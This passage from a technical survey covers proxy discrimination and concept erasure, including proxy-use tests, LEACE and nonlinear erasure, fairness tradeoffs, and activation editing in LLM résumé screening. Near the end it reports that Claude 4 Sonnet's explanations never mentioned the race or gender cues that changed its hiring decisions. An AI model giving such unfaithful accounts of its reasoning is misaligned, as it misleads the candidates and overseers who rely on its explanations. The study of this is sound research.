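Here X is the intermediate result, H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known, and H(X, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure requires prediction in both directions because, with enough inputs, almost any model's data will predict race. In the bank example, the full zip code reveals race, but race doesn't reveal the full zip code, so d is 0.5, compared with 1 for the test "is it w₁ or w₂?"

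Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the program replaces one person's intermediate result with a randomly chosen person's. Under the last rule, the replacement differs from the original half the time, and the decision changes whenever it differs, so influence is 0.5. An analyst sets thresholds ε for association and δ for influence, and counts a split as proxy use if it reaches both.

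The hiring score with +3A fails this test. Its output satisfies demographic parity, but the term 3A has an association of 1 with the forbidden factor and can change decisions. The test also flags +A in the corrected score S = 2Q − 0.5N + A, although the firm added that term to cancel an unfair effect of neighbourhood. Removing it would bring the effect back, so someone has to judge each result the test flags.

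### Why the wording of the program matters

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use can satisfy four reasonable requirements if it considers only what a program computes and not how:

1. A program that takes A as an input and lets it affect the output has proxy use.
2. Replacing A with a perfect prediction of A from other inputs doesn't change the verdict.
3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect doesn't change the verdict.
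4. A program whose inputs are independent of A has no proxy use.

The coin from earlier shows the conflict. A program that returns R XOR A uses A explicitly. Replacing A with R XOR W makes the program return R XOR (R XOR W), which equals W. By the second requirement, the program still has proxy use. But R no longer affects the output, so we can drop it under the third requirement. The only remaining input is W, which is independent of A, so by the fourth requirement the program has no proxy use.

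Datta and colleagues therefore let the verdict depend on the program's text. Two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts if only one contains a step that computes A. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) similarly shows in formal logic that a biased decision process can be equivalent to an unbiased one, given background knowledge about how variables are related.

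### Detection and repair

The detection algorithm uses a dataset to measure how strongly each sub-expression of the program is associated with the removed factor and how much it influences the decision, then lists those that reach both thresholds. It finds every case that meets the definition, as far as the dataset represents the population. A person, whom Datta and colleagues call the normative oracle, then decides which of these uses are acceptable.

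For each unacceptable use, the repair algorithm tries replacing the sub-expression, or smaller expressions within or next to it, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring association or influence below its threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least. Then it searches again. The process must end because each replacement makes the program smaller.

Datta and colleagues removed gender from the Adult data and trained a decision tree to predict income, which a bank might use to approve loans. The tree split first on "relationship", a proxy for gender. Their repair algorithm replaced a later split on education with a constant. The repaired tree still split on relationship, but that split had much less influence on the prediction. The algorithm guarantees only that no unacceptable proxy use above the thresholds remains, so weaker uses can stay.

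Deleting the offending input and retraining can work less well. A companion paper by the same team, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), treated marital status as the forbidden factor and also deleted "relationship" from the data. In the retrained tree, a branch that combined being 31 or younger, one value of the sex field, and a capital loss of at most $1,882.50 formed a new proxy. Its association and influence both reached 0.1. Deleting those three inputs too would have lowered accuracy more, so the team repaired the tree instead.

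They also inserted a perfect proxy for alcohol use into decision trees that predict students' grades. The algorithm detected the proxy every time. Agreement between the repaired and unrepaired trees fell roughly linearly as the proxy's influence grew.

The method gave less convincing results on promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven, the subject of a Supreme Court case. The overall promotion rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its separate parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues argue that this difference reveals the contentious issue in the case. But with so few people, a fair rule could easily produce such a small difference by chance.

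The main limitation is that the algorithm may miss a proxy that isn't an identifiable step but is spread over many separate terms, each with little influence. Yeom and colleagues solve part of this problem for linear models by searching over every weighted sum that keeps between 0% and 100% of each term. Their exact version finds a proxy whenever one exists, if the computation finishes properly. A faster version can prove that none exists but sometimes raises false alarms. In the crime model, they found a sum that varied 14.5 times as much as the model's final output, because other terms cancelled most of it. Terms that cancel, as in the +3A formula, therefore also occur in models that nobody designed to contain them.

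### Rival definitions

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by what would happen if someone intervened on the proxy in the world. Suppose that neighbourhood affects experience:

Q = 5 − A − 0.5N + U_Q

and that the firm uses the score S = 2Q + cN. Raising everyone's neighbourhood index by one would lower 2Q by one point and change the other term by c. Only c = 1 makes the score independent of neighbourhood. If the firm drops N from its inputs, c is 0 and neighbourhood still lowers the score through experience. Omitting a proxy is therefore enough if it doesn't affect the other inputs, but otherwise the model may need the proxy in order to cancel its effect.

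Datta and colleagues' test would flag the N in S = 2Q + N, since N is associated with A and influences the score. The same formula satisfies the definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, which also allows a remaining two-point gap because A affects experience without passing through neighbourhood. Datta and colleagues' test requires the program and data that include A, while Kilbertus and colleagues' definition requires a causal model of society.

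Tschantz compares these with several other definitions:

| Definition | What makes it proxy discrimination | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation plus use | The model uses an input that is correlated with A | Almost every input has some correlation with race |
| Datta and colleagues | An intermediate result and A predict each other, and the result affects the output | The verdict depends on how someone wrote the program |
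| Kilbertus and colleagues | Intervening on a chosen proxy changes the decisions | Someone must know the causal graph and choose the proxies |
| Omitted variable | The model relies on the input less when it also has A | The answer can depend on the training method |
| Prince and Schwarcz | The input is useful because of its link to A | Someone must know why it predicts the outcome |

Two identical inputs illustrate the difficulty with the omitted-variable test. Ridge regression, a common training method, divides the weight equally between them. Each input loses half its weight when the other is available, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

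Weerts and colleagues use two cases to illustrate the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination. In the first, an insurer uses membership of a support group for Huntington's disease to predict medical costs. This counts as proxy discrimination because membership predicts costs by revealing a genetic mutation. In the second, an employer judges applicants by their vocabulary, which could disadvantage religious applicants if education both enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. Even then, this wouldn't count, because vocabulary is useful here for revealing education rather than religion.

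Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to several related concerns and has no single correct definition. He warns that anyone trying to eliminate it entirely must either define it very narrowly or prohibit almost all classification.

### When a proxy is also evidence

An input can reveal a forbidden factor and still be relevant to the decision. The companion paper found that a tree predicting poor grades used low study time, which was a proxy for alcohol use. The team accepted this proxy because study time obviously matters for grades, but they rejected "relationship" as a proxy for marital status in the income model. No measurement of association or influence could have made that distinction, because the results would be the same if the names of the two inputs were swapped.

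Yeom and colleagues' test lets an analyst exempt one input. They tried this on an approximation of a Chicago police model that estimates people's risk of involvement in a shooting. When they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. This shows that the association comes from gang membership, but not that the police should use gang membership or that their records of it are accurate. In the crime model, exempting any one input made little difference because related inputs could replace it.

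A model can put too much weight on an acceptable input. In the retrained hiring score, the coefficient on experience rose from 2 to 2.11. The firm may be entitled to use a coefficient of 2, but the extra 0.11 comes from using low experience as a sign of group membership.

### Why neural networks are harder to search

A decision tree's questions are easy to read, and there are only so many of them. A neural network has no such list. Datta and colleagues note that their language could express a deep network, but that the resulting program would be prohibitively large. Its individual activations might also be the wrong places to look. Suppose that two activations are

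h₁ = A + R and h₂ = R

where R is unrelated to A and has a standard deviation of 10. If the groups are equally large, the squared correlation between h₁ and A is about 0.0025, so a search of single activations would find almost nothing. The next layer can still recover A exactly by subtracting h₂ from h₁.

A linear probe would find this proxy because it searches all weighted sums of the activations. But it would show only that the network could use the proxy, not whether it does. The probe would also fail if the network stored R and R XOR A instead, even though later layers could combine those two values to recover A.

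Changing a proxy to test whether a model uses it is also difficult when the input is an image or text. Weerts and colleagues explain that skin colour depends on combinations of pixel colours and positions. A saliency map, which shows how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel, may highlight a face without showing whether the network responds to skin colour or to another feature of the face. A proper test requires images that differ only in skin colour.

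Text contains many similar clues. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can often predict gender and country of origin from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, though the results vary by community and attribute. A language model may also infer race from the colleges on a résumé. Sharma suggests screening text for such clues before it reaches the model and rewriting whatever reveals too much, for example by converting a dialect into standard English. But researchers have done little to check whether this preserves the meaning, and the screen would catch only the clues that its classifier has learned to recognise.

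## Erasing the factor from internal representations

An engineer can try to remove every trace of the forbidden factor from a network's activations instead of searching for each proxy. Researchers call this concept erasure. The aim is non-encoding, but in practice nobody can test for the absence of all information. Researchers instead show that a certain class of probes predicts the factor no better than chance, and say that the activations "guard" the factor against that class. The wider the class, the stronger the result.

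### Training against an adversary

An early approach trains two networks against each other. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, split a text classifier into an encoder h, which turns a tweet into a vector, and a classifier c, which predicts a label Y from that vector. A third network, the adversary, tries to predict A from the same vector. With L for prediction error, the training goals are

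adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), A)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), Y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), A)

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the size of the reward.

In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or a sad emoji, and the factor was the author's race, which the dataset infers largely from dialect. Chance was 50%. After ordinary training, a probe predicted race from the encoder's vectors with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training brought the adversary's accuracy down to 49.0%, but race could still be predicted from the vectors. When Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets, the probe reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen.

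They found the same pattern on a second task, which was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user:

| Task and factor | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Fresh probe accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
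| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

An adversary at chance shows only that one network, with its current weights, can't predict the factor. The encoder changes at every training step, so it may move the information to where those weights don't detect it. A new probe can recover the information because it trains on an encoder that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. These changes removed more of the information, but none removed all of it.

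### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the contest with a simple loop called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe w to predict A from the vectors.
2. Delete the part of every vector that lies along w, so that this probe no longer works.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

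One test of this method used word embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of words. Before erasure, a linear probe perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%.

Each round also deletes a whole dimension, along with anything else stored there. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear probes about as well as the 35 rounds did and disturbed the rest of the space less. A theorem published the following year explains why one projection is enough.

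### Equal means and linear probes

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) considers linear predictors trained with a convex loss. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their two losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training objectives, are both convex. The theorem states that no linear predictor of A can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the groups have the same mean activations:

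E[h | A = 0] = E[h | A = 1]

Suppose every group has the same mean activation. If we replace each person's prediction from a linear predictor with their group's average prediction, the average loss can't increase, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is the prediction at the group's mean activation. The means are equal, so everyone now gets the same prediction, and this constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the means must be equal.

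LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and c the vector of covariances between each activation and A. For a binary factor, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁺(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁺c]

where Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ, or its closest equivalent if Σ has none. The fraction is a rescaled linear estimate of A, and LEACE subtracts the shift in activations that goes with it.

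In the earlier example, the two activations are h₁ = A + R and h₂ = R, where R has a standard deviation of 10 and the groups are equally large. The group means differ only in h₁. Deleting the h₁ direction would replace h₁ with a constant, typically changing it by about 10. Because h₁ − h₂ equals A, LEACE can instead subtract A − 0.5 from h₁. This changes h₁ by only 0.5 and leaves R + 0.5, which removes all information about A and keeps everything else.

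Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of short web biographies labelled by gender and profession. They trained a classifier to predict profession from BERT's final activations. Erasing gender from the activations reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the gain in fairness was lost, even though linear probes still could not predict gender from the activations.

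"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" also repeated the earlier amnesic-probing experiments on parts of speech. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of BERT's dimensions and still left some linear information about part of speech, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure with LEACE barely hurt BERT's word predictions until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With nullspace projection, the largest drop had come at layer 6, so an experiment on how a model uses a factor can give a wrong answer if removing the factor also damages other information.

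Erasing a factor from one layer may not be enough in a deep network, because later layers can turn nonlinear traces of the factor back into linear ones. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which fits LEACE to the first layer, runs the erased activations through the next layer, fits LEACE again, and so on. When they scrubbed parts of speech from the language model LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions instead left it at 0.69. A language model needs parts of speech, so this result is weak evidence of how much scrubbing race would raise the loss. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a network trained under such scrubbing would learn to store the factor nonlinearly.

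### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose one activation h is 1 or −1, equally often, for people with A = 0, and is 0 for everyone with A = 1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic-regression probe gives everyone the same prediction. But h² is 1 for everyone with A = 0 and 0 for everyone with A = 1, so a later layer that computes h² recovers A perfectly.

A simple threshold on h can also predict the group. If the groups are equally large, guessing group 0 when h is above 0.5 and group 1 otherwise is right for half of group 0 and all of group 1, or 75% of people. The theorem still holds because it covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

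If a firm used the same threshold for hiring and interviewed everyone with h above 0.5, it would interview half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. Linear erasure therefore guarantees equal average scores but not equal selection rates, even if the only remaining step is to compare one activation with a cut-off.

Real activations contain plenty of nonlinear traces of the factor. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four vision models on a dataset of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the factor to erase. The paper measured leakage as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random person with the erased attribute higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to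 fit LEACE and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

LEACE forces a linear probe's score to 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so that score is not evidence that the erasure worked. An audit should use new data and a nonlinear probe.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

To stop nonlinear probes from recovering A, a method has to match the groups' whole distributions of activations, not only their means. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can stop every possible probe without destroying other information. In the worst case, the activations could contain A in encrypted form, which no feasible probe or eraser could find. Newer methods therefore try to remove patterns that are smooth enough to detect in a finite sample.

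LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduce, still uses a linear projection but chooses it differently. It keeps r dimensions of the activations, which the columns of a matrix V define, and minimises

MMD²(VVᵀh for A = 0, VVᵀh for A = 1) + γ‖VᵀV − I‖²

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar the model's activations are for people within each group with how similar they are for people in different groups. With LEOPARD's kernel, MMD is zero only if the two groups' activation distributions are identical. The second term of LEOPARD's loss keeps VVᵀ close to a true projection. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has removed the linear signal.

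A projection can only keep or delete directions. In the example with h = ±1 and h = 0, LEOPARD would have to delete h, which loses the possibly useful difference between 1 and −1 within group 0. Saillenfest and Lemberger report this kind of loss on the tweet data, where they had to remove many dimensions to hide race.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of nonlinear encoders instead. They measure dependence with HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up the covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of A. In the example, h and A have zero covariance but h² and A don't, so HSIC is above zero. The core of the objective for a new representation Z is

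minimise HSIC(Z, A) − τ HSIC(Z, Y)

with further terms that reward Z for keeping information from the original activations. After each encoder, Obliviator makes useful information easier for the next one to find, using only functions of Z that are uncorrelated with A. Earlier kernel methods applied one fixed nonlinear transformation and then erased the factor linearly. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only probes that are linear in the transformed space.

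The simplest objective comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder e that produces Z from the activations X, and a decoder d that reconstructs X from Z and A:

minimise ‖X − d(e(X), A)‖² + λ HSIC(e(X), A)

Because the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't need to contain A for the reconstruction to succeed, but it does need everything else.

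Researchers have tested all of these methods on BERT's activations for the Bias in Bios dataset. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
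| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the autoencoder seems to hide gender about as well as the other methods while losing much less profession accuracy. On activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, it kept about 76% profession accuracy, and the gender probe reached about 57%. On a small Llama model, it kept about 81%, but the probe reached about 63%.

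Probe accuracies also vary between papers. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that an older method, KRaM, brought the gender probe's accuracy to within 3 points of chance on these biographies. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and several other older methods in a similar setting, and the best of them left the probe about 8 points above chance. Akbari's group reported the most accurate of several nonlinear probes, which probably explains part of the difference.

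Even near-chance probe accuracy doesn't establish independence. With 50 dimensions, LEOPARD kept the gender probe's accuracy within a point of chance. But a classifier that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained on those activations still predicted professions at different rates for women and men. The gap, summed over all 28 professions, was 0.29, compared with 0.57 before erasure and zero under exact independence. Probe accuracy can miss this dependence because a weak clue changes the best guess about someone's gender only if it outweighs the higher overall share of one gender.

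How much accuracy erasure sacrifices also depends on the data. Akbari and colleagues made one racial group supply up to 80% of the happy tweets and only 20% of the sad ones. The more they skewed the data, the more task accuracy they had to give up to hide race.

### The assumptions behind the autoencoder's guarantee

Simai and colleagues prove that if their objective is met perfectly, so that the decoder reconstructs the activations X exactly and Z is exactly independent of A, then Z contains as much information about X as any representation independent of A can. The proof assumes that X = f(U, A), where U contains everything else about the input and is independent of A, and that f never gives the same activations for two different pairs of U and A.

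The theorem describes an ideal encoder. It doesn't guarantee that training will find one, and a finite sample can't confirm exact independence.

The assumption about U is also unrealistic in many important cases. A biography's "everything else" includes the person's profession, which is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this problem by making one of three hidden traits depend increasingly on A. Probes for A stayed at chance throughout, so the method still hid the factor, but the encoder gradually discarded the related trait. The two unrelated traits survived almost intact. They caution that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

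The hiring example satisfies the assumption, because experience and neighbourhood are functions of A, U_Q and U_N. The ideal representation would contain only U_Q and U_N, possibly in another form. The firm could then rank people by how their experience compares with their own group's average, but not by experience itself. If experience is a legitimate reason for a decision, erasure removes information the firm should be able to use.

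### What independence costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that full independence from A forces demographic parity, which limits accuracy when the true outcome is more common in one group than another.

Suppose 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would do a job well, and a firm selects a share s of each group. If s differs from the share of good candidates in a group, the firm must make at least that many mistakes, either by rejecting good candidates or by selecting poor ones. Therefore

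error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |0.5 − s| + |s − 0.3| ≥ 0.2

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. If the firm selects 40% of each group, each has an error rate of at least 10%. If it selects 50%, it could in principle judge group 0 perfectly, but it would be wrong about at least 20% of group 1. A better network or a larger dataset cannot lower these limits, but relaxing the requirement can. If selection rates may differ by 5 percentage points, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls from 20 points to 15.

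The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the applicants, selecting 50% of each group gives a minimum overall error rate of 2%, while selecting 30% gives 18%. A firm that trains for overall accuracy would therefore tend to choose 50%, which puts all the unavoidable errors in the smaller group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts demographic parity with a requirement that both groups have equal error rates, which a perfect predictor always meets.

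The bound also takes the recorded outcomes at face value. If biased supervisors rated the workers, some of these "errors" would correct unfair ratings.

The same limit applies to the benchmarks. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the accuracy lost to erasure comes from how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and may not be inherent in the world. Their evidence is that the loss was much smaller with DeepSeek's activations than with BERT's. But some loss is unavoidable as long as women and men in the data have different professions.

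### Erasing within each outcome

Full erasure also creates score differences between equally good candidates from different groups. Suppose a score averages m for poor candidates and m + d for good ones in both groups. If 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are good, as before, group 0 averages m + 0.5d and group 1 averages m + 0.3d. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, so d must be zero and the score is useless. A useful score therefore has to treat the groups differently, for example by adding 0.2d to everyone in group 1.

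He and colleagues prove this for every linear score. They also prove that if a representation is fully independent of A, any useful score must depend on A among people with the same true outcome. This may be why retraining the profession classifier after LEACE brought back most of the gender gap. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, while LEACE equalises their averages only across all professions together. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with nullspace projection. Gender can be undetectable in the dataset as a whole but still detectable among nurses, so in some experiments they trained each round's probe on a single profession.

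A version of LEACE by He and colleagues likewise equalises the group means separately for each outcome. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the factor was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube, compared with 11% of those without.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
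|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE made diagnosis by a linear model much worse and hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. It also made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients who had a tube. A third method, which subtracts the overall mean difference between patients with and without tubes, was worse still. It raised the neural network's score for detecting tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. Part of the overall difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it creates a new difference between patients who share a diagnosis.

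The evidence for the conditional version is limited to strongly associated attributes. The X-ray result concerns one pair of attributes, with only 34 images per test set that show a tube but no collapsed lung. Across the celebrity photographs, where most pairs are weakly related, the improvement in task performance was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The conditional version also deliberately keeps whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube, so it suits cases where people accept keeping that information.

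### Why erasing a factor is different from ignoring it

The hiring firm's inputs show the difference most clearly. Apply LEACE to A, Q and N, with equally large groups. Because A is one of the inputs, LEACE can remove exactly the average difference that goes with it:

A′ = 0.5

Q′ = Q + (A − 0.5)

N′ = N − 2(A − 0.5)

If the background terms are independent of A, the new inputs are too, so no probe can recover A from them. The firm could apply its original formula, S = 2Q − 0.5N − A, to the erased records of two applicants who both have Q = 5 and N = 3 but differ in A.

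| Applicant | Q′ | N′ | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| A = 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Before erasure, the applicant with A = 1 scored one point less than their match. Afterwards they score three points more, the same as with the +3 coefficient that equalised the group averages. The eraser has to depend on A to cancel its traces in experience and neighbourhood. Perfect erasure therefore makes things worse for a firm that wants equal treatment of matched applicants, but it would satisfy one that wants to rule out every route from A, provided that the hiring equations are true.

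Even for that firm, erasure can fail if the equations are wrong. In the coin example, the value U XOR A is independent of A, yet changing A reverses it for everyone. If a network's last layer held only this value, no probe could detect A there, but every decision would still depend on A.

The autoencoder's theorem does not exclude this case. If X consists of a fair coin U and the factor A, the encoder can output Z = U XOR A. Z is independent of A, and a decoder that receives Z and A can reconstruct X perfectly. To guarantee that the decoder produces the right counterfactual when given a different value of A, Simai and colleagues must also assume that any rearrangement of U's values changes its distribution. A fair coin violates this assumption because swapping heads and tails leaves its distribution unchanged. Any continuous trait also violates it, because reversing everyone's rank leaves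 the distribution unchanged.

Ignoring a factor doesn't require erasing it either. The hiring network that stored A but returned 2Q already treated matched applicants alike.

The two requirements conflict less when the factor is unrelated to the rest of the input. For example, if an experimenter adds a user's opinion to factual questions at random, LEACE can remove the opinion from the input representation without compensating for anything else. But a later layer may already have combined the opinion with the question in a way that resembles U XOR A, which a probe for the opinion alone would miss. To check for this, an engineer has to change the opinion, rerun the network with the eraser in place, and compare the answers.

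## Editing activations while the model decides

A company that screens résumés with a language model may want to remove a factor's influence without retraining the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by editing the activations of four open models as they evaluated candidates. The edit reduced racial gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5.

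### Moving every activation to the midpoint

Their method, affine concept editing, treats a factor as a direction in activation space. For each layer it has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about members of two groups, and compute each group's mean activations, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ. This "whitening" stops the most variable coordinates from dominating. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
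3. Compute each mean's reading along u, which is its inner product with u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model runs, shift every activation v along u until its reading is b.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

b = ½(u·r₊ + u·r₋)

v′ = v − (u·v − b)u

Karvonen and Marks make this shift at every layer and every token, with one term for race and another for gender.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with means r₊ = (7, 4) and r₋ = (1, 0), and σ = (2, 1). The difference between the means is (6, 4). Whitening turns this into (3, 4), and rescaling to unit length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The two means have readings of 7.4 and 0.6, so b is their midpoint, 4. An activation vector of (7, 6) has a reading of 9, which is 5 above b. Subtracting 5u = (3, 4) moves it to (4, 2), which has a reading of 4.

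In this example, setting every reading to zero would be simpler but not neutral, because zero lies below the average of both groups. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) note that typical activations often lie far from zero, and for this reason they introduced affine editing to control whether models refuse requests. In one model, zeroing the refusal direction produced gibberish, while moving activations to a measured average kept the text coherent. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that zeroing the race and gender directions worked on two of their models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

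Affine editing with whitening guarantees only that the reading along u is the same for everyone. It does not fully erase the factor, even from linear probes. In the example, the edit moves the two group means to (4.96, 1.28) and (3.04, 2.72). Both now have a reading of 4, but they are still a third of their original distance apart, because whitening turned u away from the line between the original means. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe could therefore still do better than guessing.

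### Bias that returns in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested commercial and open models on real IT résumés, varying the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a generic setting, the instructions worked, and the open models' racial gaps stayed below 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

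Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's description made little difference. Post-training may be a cause, since Wang and colleagues found that it shifts models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds. Newer models may behave differently. In their audit, which used different prompts, Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models had disappeared by 2026.

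Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so a real screening system could behave differently.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent demographics. None of its explanations for these decisions mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, calling her government experience transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but random changes would not favour the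 same groups so consistently.

### What the edit changed

Editing reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. Karvonen and Marks learned the directions from a separate synthetic dataset, so the edit had to generalize to résumés and prompts unlike those in that dataset.

The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of that gap, although its race direction was derived from names. This suggests that names and colleges feed into a shared representation. That representation may include more than race, because the colleges may also differ in prestige, which the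 direction could encode too.

The costs varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Candidates accepted before editing, realistic prompt | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

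With generic prompts, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger shifts with realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising one group's acceptance rate to the other's increases the average by half the gap between them, so closing a 12-point racial gap and an equally large gender gap this way would add 12 points in total. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient for some other reason as well.

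### Race subspaces that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college applicants and job candidates. In Gemma's activations, they found a subspace, or set of directions, that they identified with race. It took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. To remove bias, they replaced the part of the activations in this subspace with its average over all races, at the last token of one layer.

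The bias score comes from giving each set of qualifications a White, a Black, an Asian and a Latino name and taking the standard deviation of the model's four decisions. It is 0 if the four decisions agree in every case and 50 if they always split two against two.

| Where they used the edit on Gemma | Bias score, before and after | Acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5, 5.8 | 55%, 60% |
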